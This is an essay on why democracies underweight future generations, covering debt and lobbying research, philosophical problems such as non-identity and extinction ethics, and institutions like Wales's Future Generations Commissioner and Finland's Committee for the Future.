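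Economists disagree about whether government debt makes future generations poorer. Econlib's *Government Debt and Future Generations* describes Paul Krugman's argument that debt cannot make Americans as a group poorer, because future interest payments will mostly move money from some Americans to others. James Buchanan had argued the opposite since 1958, reviving a view that Essential Scholars' *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) presents as the usual one among economists before Keynes. He reasoned that people who buy government bonds bear no burden, because they buy voluntarily and expect to profit, and that the burden falls on whoever must later pay taxes to repay them. Both arguments are partly right. The country uses up a project's concrete and labour during construction, but borrowing still determines who pays, and interest owed to foreign lenders leaves the country.

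Politicians may also borrow because they expect to lose office. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that take turns in government and want different kinds of public spending. Suppose one party prefers defence and the other prefers schools. If the defence party borrows to spend more on defence now, a later government must cut spending to repay the debt. If the schools party is in power by then, the cut will fall on schools, which the defence party values less. The model therefore predicts more debt when parties disagree more sharply and when the government is less likely to be re-elected. This prediction holds even if voters are well informed and care about the future.

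These theories make it puzzling that voters do not borrow as much as lenders will allow. The United States, for example, ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. *Rotten Parents and Disciplined Children* (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti 2012) offers an explanation that does not rely on concern for descendants. In its model, people live for two periods, working in the first and living on savings in the second. Old voters want generous public services and high debt, because they will die before the debt has to be repaid. Young voters oppose heavy borrowing because it would force a future government to cut the public services they expect to need in old age.

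This restraint would disappear if old people had no use for public services, because the young would then have no reason to protect those services and every voter would choose the maximum debt. It also weakens as the old gain political weight, for example when young people don't vote. Countries that value public services highly, or provide them well, should borrow less. Song and colleagues suggest this may explain why Scandinavian governments have less debt than those of Greece and Italy, though many other differences between those countries could also explain it.

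Future generations benefit most from this restraint, although voters do not exercise it for their sake. In the model, if today's voters could fix fiscal policy for both periods of their lives, young and old would agree to leave the maximum debt to the next generation. The unborn are better off only because the next election lets a new group of young voters protect its own old age. This would not protect them from a cost that arrived after all of today's voters had died.

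### Does lobbying change policy?

In all these models, pressure influences policy by assumption. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues tested this assumption on 98 issues in US federal politics. They sampled lobbyists from disclosure records, asked each about a recent issue, and followed those issues for about four years, interviewing more than 300 lobbyists and officials in all. Around 60% of the issues ended with no change in policy. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other, and having allies in government predicted success better than money did.

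Money may still matter despite this finding. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, which made the two sides' resources more equal. Existing policy may also reflect what powerful groups won in the past, in which case they can succeed by preventing change. Because the sample began with lobbyists, it excluded proposals that nobody lobbied for. The finding suggests that defending last year's funding is usually easier than winning an increase.

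Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002, they checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years. Affluent Americans and organised interest groups both had substantial effects. Average citizens' opinions had almost no independent effect once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of those two groups.

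Critics replied that average and affluent Americans want much the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary voters have no influence, but it has little bearing on the result for organised groups. Pollsters also seldom ask about small budget lines, so neither side's figures are much use for judging decisions that the public never hears of.

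### Which programmes grow and acquire defenders

Programmes for older people are the standard example of public spending that built its own constituency. In fiscal year 2024, Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, accounted for about a third of federal spending. The Urban Institute's annual *Kids' Share* reports have put children's share at roughly a tenth in recent years. State and local governments pay for most schooling, which narrows the gap, but total public spending per person is still about twice as high for older people as for children.

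Voting power is only part of the explanation. Pension programmes have supporters of all ages because most workers hope to draw a pension one day and many have parents who already do. Social Security benefits also rise by formula without a new vote each year, whereas many children's programmes depend on annual appropriations.

The programmes did help to make older people politically active. Walker counted new organisations for the elderly formed after 1965, and Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) found a change among individuals too. Richer people usually take more part in politics than poorer people, but poorer retirees, who depend most on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to act to defend it.

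A subsidy can also preserve the group that lobbies for it. *Inefficient Redistribution* uses the example of farmers, whose political power depends on their numbers. A government could support them more cheaply with payments that did not depend on farming, but some would then quit farming and the lobby would shrink. Higher crop prices keep existing farmers in business and attract new ones. This may explain why wasteful subsidies survive even though Becker's model implies that competition between interest groups should favour cheaper methods.

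People will not defend a benefit they do not know they receive. Suzanne Mettler reported in *The Submerged State* (2011) that 60% of Americans who claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme. The deduction has survived anyway, with help from estate agents and housebuilders, who know how much they gain from it.

These theories therefore predict that programmes will grow if they pay identifiable people enough for them to notice, particularly if the money reaches many districts and continues without an annual vote. They predict that programmes will stay small, or have budgets that rise more slowly than inflation, if their benefits are thinly spread or hard to see, as is true of many safety programmes. Such a programme can still gain defenders if it employs enough staff or pays enough contractors, laboratories and local governments. However,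 those defenders may resist changes that would serve the programme's purpose better but cost them money.

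## Why people not yet born cannot be represented like voters

Officials and contractors can defend a safety programme, and they have a reason to because they want to keep their jobs. People born after 2100 may have more at stake in the programme, but no incentive can organise them before they exist. Selective incentives, such as insurance discounts and fines, work only on people who are alive to receive or pay them.

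Non-existence also differs from free riding because selfish voters have no reason to support a compulsory levy that benefits only people not yet born. In the earlier example of a $10 million campaign, a levy of 3 cents per US resident would bring each of them an expected benefit of $7.58, so even selfish residents would vote for it. If the whole benefit instead arrived in 2200, the levy would leave every living resident 3 cents poorer, and selfish residents would vote against it.

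Philosophers who treat morality as a bargain from which everyone gains have difficulty accounting for future generations. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999) points out that the living gain nothing by saving for later generations, who cannot threaten them. The philosopher John Rawls eventually proposed a rule that does not depend on gain: each generation should save as much as it would want earlier generations to have saved. The rule is attractive, but later generations cannot enforce it.

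### Presentism

In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls the bias in laws towards present over future generations "presentism". He traces it to four features of democracies. Most people prefer benefits now to benefits later, and responsive governments act on that preference. Supporters of democracy usually hold that people are the best judges of the laws they live under, which favours those who can already report their experience. Politicians serve for a few years and want results within that time. Older voters are numerous, so governments tend to favour them over children.

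Presentism differs from ordinary short-sightedness. A 30-year-old who opposes pandemic preparedness and dies in a pandemic at 50 has misjudged their own interests, and a campaigner could have appealed to those interests. But an appeal to self-interest cannot persuade a selfish voter to protect someone born in 2150.

Thompson also sees some good in presentism, because it makes democracies less willing to sacrifice living people to a utopian plan. Presentism is not a reason to prefer autocracy, since the unborn cannot dismiss an autocrat either. *The Semi-Future Democracy* (Santos Campos, 2024) cites an index of countries' concern for future generations on which democracies averaged 60 and autocracies 42. *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, reports that democracies do better on forest preservation, fiscal sustainability and early education.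 Democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the gap.

### The argument for a proxy

The usual argument for giving future people a representative runs as follows.

1. Everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.
2. Today's decisions will affect people who do not exist yet.
3. People who cannot speak for themselves can have a say through somebody who speaks for them.
4. Therefore, somebody should speak for future people when governments make these decisions.

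The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö shows that a sceptic can easily use this argument against the all-affected principle. If everyone affected by a decision must take part in it, and future people are affected but cannot take part, then the principle demands the impossible. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö avoids that conclusion by denying that political decisions affect distant future people at all. Other critics doubt the principle itself, or doubt that people could have a say through a proxy.

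### How far the all-affected principle reaches

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It helps explain why excluding women from voting was unjust, since men made decisions that shaped women's lives without having to answer to them. It also gives a reason to question national borders, because a decision in Washington can endanger people in Lagos.

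However, the version of the principle that Zwarthoed (2018) quotes in *Political Representation of Future Generations* covers everyone whose interests any possible decision would probably affect. Taken literally, it could give nearly everyone on Earth a vote in every country. A narrower version would need a new electorate for each decision. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, notes that an energy policy and a social security reform may affect quite different future people. Officials would have to predict a policy's effects before they knew who should vote on it. For dangerous technology, people often disagree about those effects. For example, whether a budget for testing AI models matters to people in 2200 depends on whether the models could cause a catastrophe.

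Future people could also outvote the living. At roughly the current rate of 130 million births a year, 13 billion people will be born in the next century, more than twice the number of adults alive today. If each had one vote, cast by a proxy, the proxies would win every vote on which they agreed. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would help with routine decisions, but not with catastrophic risk, where future people may have the most to lose.

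One way to narrow the principle is to count only people whom a law legally binds. Zwarthoed describes an argument that today's laws do not bind future people, because each generation can repeal the laws it inherits. This is a fair point about pensions or tax rates, but it has little force for an engineered virus that has already escaped, because repealing a law would not remove the virus.

Some democratic theorists do not rely on the principle. In *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, Fritsch starts from the idea that citizens take turns ruling and being ruled, and argues that future generations are owed a fair turn too. On this account, the living have a duty to leave later citizens something to govern, which is easier to fulfil than a duty to give them votes now.

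The powers a proxy needs depend on why it exists. Zwarthoed separates arguments from justice, which treat representation as a way to get fairer results, from arguments from democracy, which hold that future people are owed a share of power. An advisory body is enough for justice if it works, but it may not be enough for democracy. Even if a proxy had a seat in parliament, people not yet born could not help write or amend the constitution that creates the seat. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* therefore concludes that full democratic legitimacy between generations is impossible.

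The all-affected principle is convincing as a demand that governments take people's interests into account, but much less so as a rule for deciding who gets a vote.

### Policies that change who is born

Today's decisions influence which people will be born, which complicates the claim that those decisions affect future people. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and the differences spread with each generation. In a passage that Tännsjö quotes, Parfit found it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy.

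Suppose a government chooses a cheap way of burying nuclear waste over a safer one. Three hundred years later the waste leaks, and a woman named Anna develops cancer at 60 after an otherwise good life. Anna would never have existed under the safer policy, so she cannot truthfully say that the government made her worse off. Neither can any other victim whose life was worth living.

Tännsjö sorts future people into three groups to show how general this is. Necessary people will exist whatever the government decides, but few of them remain after a couple of generations, and he thinks major policies hardly affect those few. Actual people will exist because of the decision, so they would not have been better off without it. Merely possible people would have existed only if the decision had gone the other way, and it is hard to affect someone who never exists. Tännsjö still believes the cheap burial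 would be wrong, even though it would wrong no one in particular. He thinks voters should reject it because they are looking for the morally right answer, not because they are adding up everyone's interests.

Zwarthoed notes that whichever policy a proxy for future people supports, the people born under that policy will owe their existence to it. From their point of view, the proxy can never choose wrongly, so it is hard to say what representing them well would mean.

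One reply changes the meaning of "harm". The Blog of the APA argues that future people will have rights once they are born, so the living have a duty not to violate those rights in advance. On this view, the leak can violate Anna's right to safe water even though she is glad to be alive. Tännsjö allows that people can use "harm" this way, but thinks it departs from the ordinary meaning, in which harming someone makes them worse off than they would have been.

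The non-identity problem also matters less for dangers that may arrive soon. If an engineered virus escapes in 2040, most of its victims will be people alive today, and no policy can change who they are. Nearly all the victims of an escape in 2140 would be people not yet born, but the officials who run the laboratory in 2139 will still be able to harm them in the ordinary sense. The problem is mainly a reason not to blame today's government for a disaster in the distant future.

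Most people would probably still think the cheap burial was wrong after hearing about Anna's parents. If they are right, what matters is how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. A proxy can argue that future people should live well, but that is closer to defending a principle than to representing a client.

### Speaking for people who cannot answer

Even if future people have interests that a proxy could defend, they could not choose or dismiss the proxy. Setälä points out that they also lack the informal controls that living people have between elections. If a campaign group misrepresents farmers, they can write to newspapers or start a rival group, but when a campaigner claims to speak for people in 2200, only other living people can object.

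Setälä distinguishes two ways representing future people can go wrong. Misrepresentation is a mistaken or self-serving account of what they need, and negligence is a failure to give their needs enough weight, even when everyone understands them. Better forecasts and open debate can correct a mistaken account, but may do little to sway a government that understands the danger and would rather spend the money on current voters.

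Santos Campos suggests testing the idea of representing the unborn by asking whether the dictators of past centuries represented people alive today when they spoke about their nation's future. His students tend to be divided over such questions, although they agree that they have duties to future people. The preamble to the US Constitution promised liberty to "our Posterity", but the Constitution also protected the slave trade until 1808. Its framers would have been poor representatives of an enslaved person born in 1850, who could not respond to them in 1787.

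Not knowing what future people will want is a less serious problem for policy on catastrophic risk than for most other policies. Nobody knows whether people in 2300 will want national parks, as Thompson says, but they will almost certainly not want toxic chemicals or chronic disease. It is harder to know what they would give up for safety, and their interests will conflict, so a single proxy could not represent them all. Suppose a rule delays a risky kind of medical research by ten years. Someone who falls ill in 2045 may die for lack of a treatment, while someone born in 2245 would still get the treatment, and an accident would be less likely to have destroyed their society before then.

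Thompson proposes a narrower role for the proxy, which he calls democratic trusteeship. The living act as trustees of the democratic process rather than of future people's welfare in general. In the weaker version, the living should leave later citizens at least as much capacity to govern themselves as the living have now. In the stronger version, they should leave as much as they can without reducing their own. A trustee does not need to know what later citizens will want or which people they will be, so the approach avoids much of the problems of ignorance and non-identity.

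Trusteeship gives clear reasons to prevent a permanent dictatorship and weaker reasons to prevent a pandemic that kills a tenth of the population but leaves parliament and the courts working. A trustee could argue that mass death weakens democracy, but that seems a strange reason to oppose mass death.

In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Morten Byskov and Keith Hyams instead argue that a legitimate representative must be willing and able to act in ways that future generations would approve of if they could. They compare this to decisions about an unconscious patient, where a relative has to ask what the patient would have chosen. In climate policy, they think this favours people whom climate change has already hurt. Such people know what the damage is like, and their experience is harder to fake than concern. Psychological research also suggests that shared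 experience produces empathy, which motivates people to help.

Flood victims may want relief now, paid for with debt that later generations will have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that both groups often benefit from the same measures, such as reducing poverty, and that empathy will restrain the victims' self-interest. They do not expect the representative to be neutral, and would leave the surrounding institutions to balance present and future interests.

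The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because the relative has usually known the patient for years. The proposal also covers only climate planning and would be harder to apply to unprecedented dangers. Bereaved families and nurses might represent the victims of a future pandemic well, but nobody has lived through anything close to human extinction.

Zwarthoed discusses another objection, which philosophers call the Münchhausen problem, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If the living do not care enough about future people, they will not appoint good proxies, and if they do care enough, they do not need proxies. But hearing the case for future people may change some legislators' minds, and many voters may care but rarely think about the subject. A proxy can help in both situations, though probably not in a country where most voters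 are determined to ignore the future.

### Extinction

The case for a proxy is hardest to make for extinction, the worst outcome, because it leaves no later generations to represent. A catastrophe with survivors would still be followed by generations who live in a poorer or more dangerous world. Tännsjö considers a choice between a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people and one with many moderately happy people. Nobody would protest in any of these futures, because the happy people have no complaint and the empty future has nobody to make one.

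Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time, and they would have every reason to object, but most of the adults among them would have had a vote. People who would be born later have no voice in a decision that risks extinction, and if extinction happens they will never exist. If humanity survives, they will have faced a real risk of never being born, but it is not clear that this risk harmed them.

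Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if future people are never born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. His view is plausible if each good life makes the world better. With a world population of about 8 billion, the larger war kills only about 80 million more people, but it also prevents every later birth. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another 10,000 years at 130 million births a year, the larger war prevents 1.3 trillion births.

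On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Preventing a happy life deprives nobody, so the 1.3 trillion lives do not count, and the larger war is worse mainly because of the extra 80 million deaths. This view fits the common belief that couples do nothing wrong by choosing not to have children. But in its strict form it also implies that the government did nothing wrong to Anna, which fewer people will accept.

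The total view counts every good life, so a proxy would represent a great many possible people. Tännsjö considers how they might vote on a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. With one vote each, the larger group would win. If votes were weighted by how much each person has at stake, the happy ten billion would win, but a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would still outvote them. Parfit called this preference for an enormous population of poor lives the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it, but many philosophers do not. Proxies for possible people might also vote against contraception.

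Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory of population ethics can meet a set of conditions that each seem weak and reasonable on their own, so no theory is likely to satisfy everybody. Anyone who claimed to represent the people whom extinction would prevent from existing would therefore have to take a side in an unresolved dispute, without being able to ask those people which side they prefer.

Extinction could still be the worst thing that ever happened. People who believe that lost future lives matter can say so as voters and try to persuade others. But that is their own moral argument, and calling it representation adds little. Extinction would also kill everyone alive, which may by itself justify a great deal of prevention, even to people who reject that argument.

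### Reasons to give the unborn no special voice

Expected economic growth is a good argument against saving money simply so that later generations can consume more, but a poor one against preventing catastrophes. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people a century from now will be more than four times as rich as people today. Some sceptics therefore think that future people will do well enough without help, and that asking the living to make sacrifices for them would resemble taxing the poor to help the rich. But the growth forecast assumes that no catastrophe interrupts it. Thompson adds that wealth may not repair some losses, such as a ruined climate or citizens' lost confidence in democracy.

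A related objection is that people who are poor today have a stronger claim than those who will be poor in the future. Thompson replies that distant descendants cannot be sorted by country, so concern for foreigners and concern for future people overlap. The two concerns may overlap, but money spent on a vaccine stockpile still cannot buy food for hungry children this year.

Safety rules can also slow down technology that would benefit future people. If a cure arrives in 2050 instead of 2040, a patient who needed it by 2045 may die, but someone born in 2300 is hardly affected. People in the distant future therefore have much less to gain from speed than from humanity's survival, unless faster technology itself makes survival more likely, as a better vaccine might. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe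 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That figure depends on counting all the lives that might follow. On a person-affecting view, patients already alive have a much stronger case for speed.

The sceptics' best argument may be that people care about their children. Today's parents want their children to inherit a safe country, and those children will want the same for their own, so each generation passes on institutions it has reason to maintain. Thompson objects that this concern weakens for more distant generations, while many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead.

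His objection is strong for buried waste that might leak in 2300, when no living person's grandchildren will be alive. It is weaker for a catastrophe that might happen in 2050, which parents already have reason to prevent for their children's sake, although they too can free ride on others' efforts. Preventing it would also benefit people born in 2300, who need humanity to survive 2050, without anyone having to speak for them.

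## Institutions that speak for future people

Several countries have appointed someone to speak for future people. Most of these representatives can only give advice, but Israel's could delay bills, and Hungary's could go to court. Reformers have proposed stronger versions, with votes in the legislature or a veto over new laws.

| Body | Main power | Who appoints or appointed it | Where its information comes or came from | How its members leave or left |
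|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Advice to parliament | Parliament, with seats shared among all parties | A government report every four years and its own research | Voters can unseat them |
| Israel's commissioner, 2001–2006 | Delay of bills | The Speaker, after a special parliamentary committee made the choice | Draft laws and wide rights to official information | The term ended and nobody took over |
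| Hungary's commissioner, 2008–2011 | Court cases and demands to stop environmental damage | Parliament | Citizens' complaints and its own investigations | A new constitution ended the separate post |
| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | Advice and formal reviews | Welsh ministers, after consulting a parliamentary committee | Public bodies, which must supply information for a review | After seven years, or sooner if ministers find the commissioner unfit, unable or unwilling to serve |

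Living politicians chose all of these proxies and could cut their budgets or abolish them, so each proxy depends on the people it is supposed to restrain.

### Israel and Hungary

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. The World Future Council (2016) describes it as a body inside parliament that would spot bills harmful to future generations and have the means to stop them. The commissioner, Judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on any bill and propose new ones. Parliament's research centre supplied neutral information, but Shoham told a committee, according to the Knesset transcript, that the law required the commission to take a position.

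FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) suggests that the commission's most significant power was its ability to delay bills. The commissioner had a right to enough time to prepare an opinion. Because legislatures work to deadlines, a delayed bill may never reach a vote, and Jones and colleagues call this power an effective veto.

When Shoham's five-year term ended, nobody replaced him. The official reason seems to have been cost, but Knesset members also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. Five members tried to revive the commission with a bill, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021*, which defined future generations as people not yet born who would one day belong to the country's population. Israel still has no such commission.

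Hungary's commissioner had stronger legal powers but a narrower subject. The constitution then guaranteed a right to a healthy environment, and citizens could complain to the commissioner about violations. The commissioner had to be an expert in environmental law with no recent party ties. Jones and colleagues report that the office took on more than 200 substantive cases a year and won many of them. It could also demand, with police backing, that someone stop a damaging activity. But individual complaints took up time that the office could have spent on national policy.

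Hungary's right-wing Fidesz party won power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution in 2011. The new constitution merged the country's four specialist commissioners into one office, and the commissioner for future generations lost most of their powers and much of their budget.

Jones and colleagues conclude that politicians reject institutions that receive too much power too early. They may be right, but two cases are weak evidence. Hungary's merger also included the commissioners for data protection and ethnic minorities, so it was not aimed only at the defender of future generations. Weak institutions can also be abolished. In 2010 the British government abolished its Sustainable Development Commission, which could only advise. The commission was easy to close because it had no statute of its own, and Welsh politicians took this as a reason to put their commissioner into law.

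### Finland

Finland's committee has lasted longest. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament, so they can press their colleagues informally, but they cannot block a bill or act on a citizen's complaint. Every four years the government publishes a report on the country's future, and the committee writes a reply, which governments have tended to adopt.

This suggests that the committee has real influence, though informal pressure leaves little record of which decisions it changed. The committee usefully makes some legislators spend time on the long term, but its members answer to today's voters, and none of them has a duty to put future people first.

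### The Welsh Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national goals and to take account of long-term effects. The duty now applies to 55 bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales promotes the duty and monitors how well these bodies carry it out.

The commissioner's strongest power is a review under section 20 of the Act. A body under review must supply information, and it must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons. Jones and colleagues overstate this power when they describe the recommendations as binding.

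A schedule to the Act gives ministers considerable power over the office: they fund it, approve the number of staff and can change its budget request before the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, sees it. The office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

The latest official review of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act is the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (March 2026). The committee found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Few of the nearly 350 citizens who took part in its public engagement knew about the Act, and some organisations complained of box-ticking. The Auditor General had already found that some public bodies gave the Act little or no explicit thought.

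It is hard to show that the Act changed particular decisions. The best-known candidate is First Minister Mark Drakeford's decision in 2019 to cancel a motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the commissioner at the time, had campaigned against the motorway, but Drakeford cited its cost and environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without the Act. A clearer case is a seaweed farm that, according to Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, used the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence. But three organisations told the Senedd committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision, though they may have meant in court.

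Derek Walker, the current Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, claims broader effects. His office's *A Year of Impact, Powering Change* reports that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of his 2025 recommendations, and that every local partnership of public services is now assessing climate risks, up from half before. These are the office's own figures, and other pressures, including hotter summers, may also have led the partnerships to assess these risks.

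The commissioner had less success with funding. Walker asked the Welsh Government to set aside a protected and growing sum for prevention, and the government refused. It argued that earmarking reduces public bodies' control over their own budgets, and that prevention is hard to separate from other spending. It gave the same answer when the Auditor General asked for other ways to encourage preventive spending. This matters for safety spending because Wales has a stronger legal commitment to future people than almost any other country, yet its government would not reserve money to prevent harm to them.

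The Senedd committee wants the commissioner to be able to start court cases. It also wants the Senedd, rather than ministers, to appoint and fund the office, with the change in place by early 2029. As an example of ministerial control, it cited a change in accounting rules that stopped commissioners from saving money in one year to pay for reviews in another. By the time of the inquiry there had been only two section 20 reviews, both under Howe. Walker has since launched one on renewable energy, which the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) calls Project Ynni.

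Witnesses disagreed about stronger enforcement. Some cited what had happened in Israel, and others feared that public bodies would concentrate on legal compliance and stop asking for advice. A new Welsh Government took office in May 2026, before anyone had acted on the main proposals. Walker urged the new Senedd to set up its own Committee for the Future, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Think 100 Years Ahead Not 100 Days*. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) set out a plan to ask ministers for a fresh response to the 2025 recommendations by 1 November.

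### The UN declaration

World leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations in September 2024. It commits governments to take future people's interests into account, but it is not a treaty, no court can enforce it, and it created no body with power over national decisions. The General Assembly is due to review progress in its session beginning in 2028.

The declaration noted a proposal for a special envoy for future generations. Later reports conflict over whether the post exists. Price wrote in February 2026 that the UN had proposed an envoy, while Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* reported that the UN had created one. Even if someone holds the post, an envoy can only try to persuade governments.

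### Courts, vetoes and extra votes

People who hold no office can also ask a court to let them speak for future generations. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. Such proxies are unelected. They supply the evidence, and the judge decides whether to hear them.

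Germany's Constitutional Court did not need a proxy for future people in 2021, because it relied on the rights of young people already alive. It ordered changes to the climate law because delaying emissions cuts would restrict their freedom, and held that people not yet born have no individual basic rights. Both courts could point to a constitution and a specific government decision. A lawsuit over a small testing budget would be harder, because a judge would have to find a legal duty to spend more.

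The philosopher Rupert Read has proposed a third house of the British parliament, whose members would be chosen at random, like jurors. They could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of existing ones. Jones and colleagues reject the idea as unworkable because institutions with vetoes have not lasted. The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli has suggested a milder rule, under which a third of legislators could delay a bill or call a referendum on it if it might seriously harm later generations. His rule would require no new representatives for future people, since legislators already elected by voters would use it.

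The British political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, elected by members of the sustainability movement. These representatives would at least have voters who could dismiss them, but those voters would be living environmentalists rather than future people.

Other reformers want to give some living voters more influence than others. Under Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, parents cast extra votes for their children. Age-weighted voting would give younger adults' votes more weight because they will live with the results for longer. In *Representing future generations in the political process*, Baumann (2020) is sceptical of age-weighting because people can easily agree on "one person, one vote", and unequal votes invite misuse. Both schemes would mostly help children and young adults rather than people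 born in 2150.

### Imaginary future people

Japanese researchers have tested the cheaper method of asking an ordinary participant to speak for later generations. In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo, Komiya, Mifune and Saijo (2017) put students into groups of three and arranged the groups in a chain, with each group representing a generation. Each group chose one of two sums of money and divided it among its members. The first group could take the equivalent of about $36 or $27. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by $9, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

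In one experiment, groups of three chose between a sustainable option and a larger sum that gave them $9 more but left every later group with $9 less. If five groups followed, they would lose $45 in total. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of the later generations.

This is a large effect for a proxy with no veto and no extra vote. However, the later generations were other students, who already existed and would soon be paid. Participants may also have inferred from the assigned role what the researchers hoped to see. And the groups had only three members, who were choosing between $36 and $27 without pressure from industry lobbying or elections.

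The results may also depend on where people live. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran the game in Bangladesh and found that city dwellers chose the sustainable option less often than villagers.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real policy. Some residents discussed the town's plans as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated a shared list of measures. *Reconciling Intergenerational Conflicts with Imaginary Future Generations* (Hara et al., 2019) reports that more than half of the agreed measures came from the imaginary future residents. The town later set up an office to use the approach in planning, and Japanese cities including Suita and Matsumoto have held similar exercises.

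The Yahaba trial shows that the method can work outside a laboratory and affect what residents recommend. It is weaker evidence of what governments will do, because few residents took part and they did not have to fund what they recommended. But the method is cheap enough for a budget committee to try, and politicians have little reason to abolish a proxy whose role ends with the meeting.

### Catastrophic technology

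Most of these bodies have worked on the environment, planning, health or public services. Jones and colleagues found that only Israel's commission had an explicit mandate to consider risks from technology. The notes to its founding law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering. Finland's committee must also consider technology's effects on society, and in 2018 it published a study of 100 radical technologies. The study mainly covered how they might transform Finnish life, rather than the narrower question of whether any of them could kill a tenth of humanity.

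A proxy for future people can work on AI without addressing its catastrophic risks, as has happened in Wales. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales lists AI as a critical focus in the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). In November 2026 Walker, the commissioner, asked ministers to pause approvals for AI data centres until they had issued national guidance. According to Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, the reasons were energy, water, the climate and the effects on nearby communities. A poll for the commissioner found that 66% of people in Wales were worried about data centres' use of natural resources.

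Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* reports that on 2 December the Welsh Government said it was discussing another data centre, at a former opencast coal mine in the Dulais Valley. The commissioner had drawn attention to the issue but had no power to stop the talks.

The commissioner should not be blamed for leaving out engineered viruses or loss of control over AI, because Welsh ministers decide on planning applications, while the British government handles national security and most technology regulation. Still, the case suggests that proxies for future people tend to deal with the part of a technology that their own government controls and local people can see.

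The main British attempt to put catastrophic risk on Parliament's agenda was the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are informal associations of members of both houses and cannot amend or delay a bill. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan proposed the group, and Jones then helped establish it with support from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Outside organisations often run these groups, which makes them a convenient way for backers to reach legislators.

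The group held events on long-term and extreme risks and supported an unsuccessful bill to extend Welsh-style duties to the rest of the United Kingdom. It also claimed some credit for a House of Lords inquiry into government planning for major risks. The inquiry's 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, urged ministers to prepare better for severe emergencies. The inquiry is probably the clearest example of a future-generations group influencing the debate on catastrophic risk, but connecting the group to any later increase in safety spending is much harder.

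On catastrophic risk, a specialised agency may do more for future people than a general representative. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes broad reforms, such as an ombudsman for the future, from targeted ones, such as a body that prepares for pandemics. A broad office can respond to unforeseen dangers, but it has to divide a small budget among many issues, from rivers to school meals, and those with living constituents are likely to crowd out the rest.

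### The proxy's own politics

The main objection to all these bodies is that a proxy can present its own politics as the wishes of future people, and, as Baumann points out, nobody can check whether future people would agree. The Welsh commissioner's annual achievements include a 38% increase in public bodies accredited for paying a "real living wage" and more Welsh vegetables in schools. Both may be good policies, but they mainly benefit people alive today, and voters disagree about how high wages should be.

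In Commissioner Walker's defence, it was elected legislators who put equality, culture and the Welsh language among the Act's goals. But that makes the office look more like an ordinary agency carrying out the Senedd's wishes than a representative of people in 2150.

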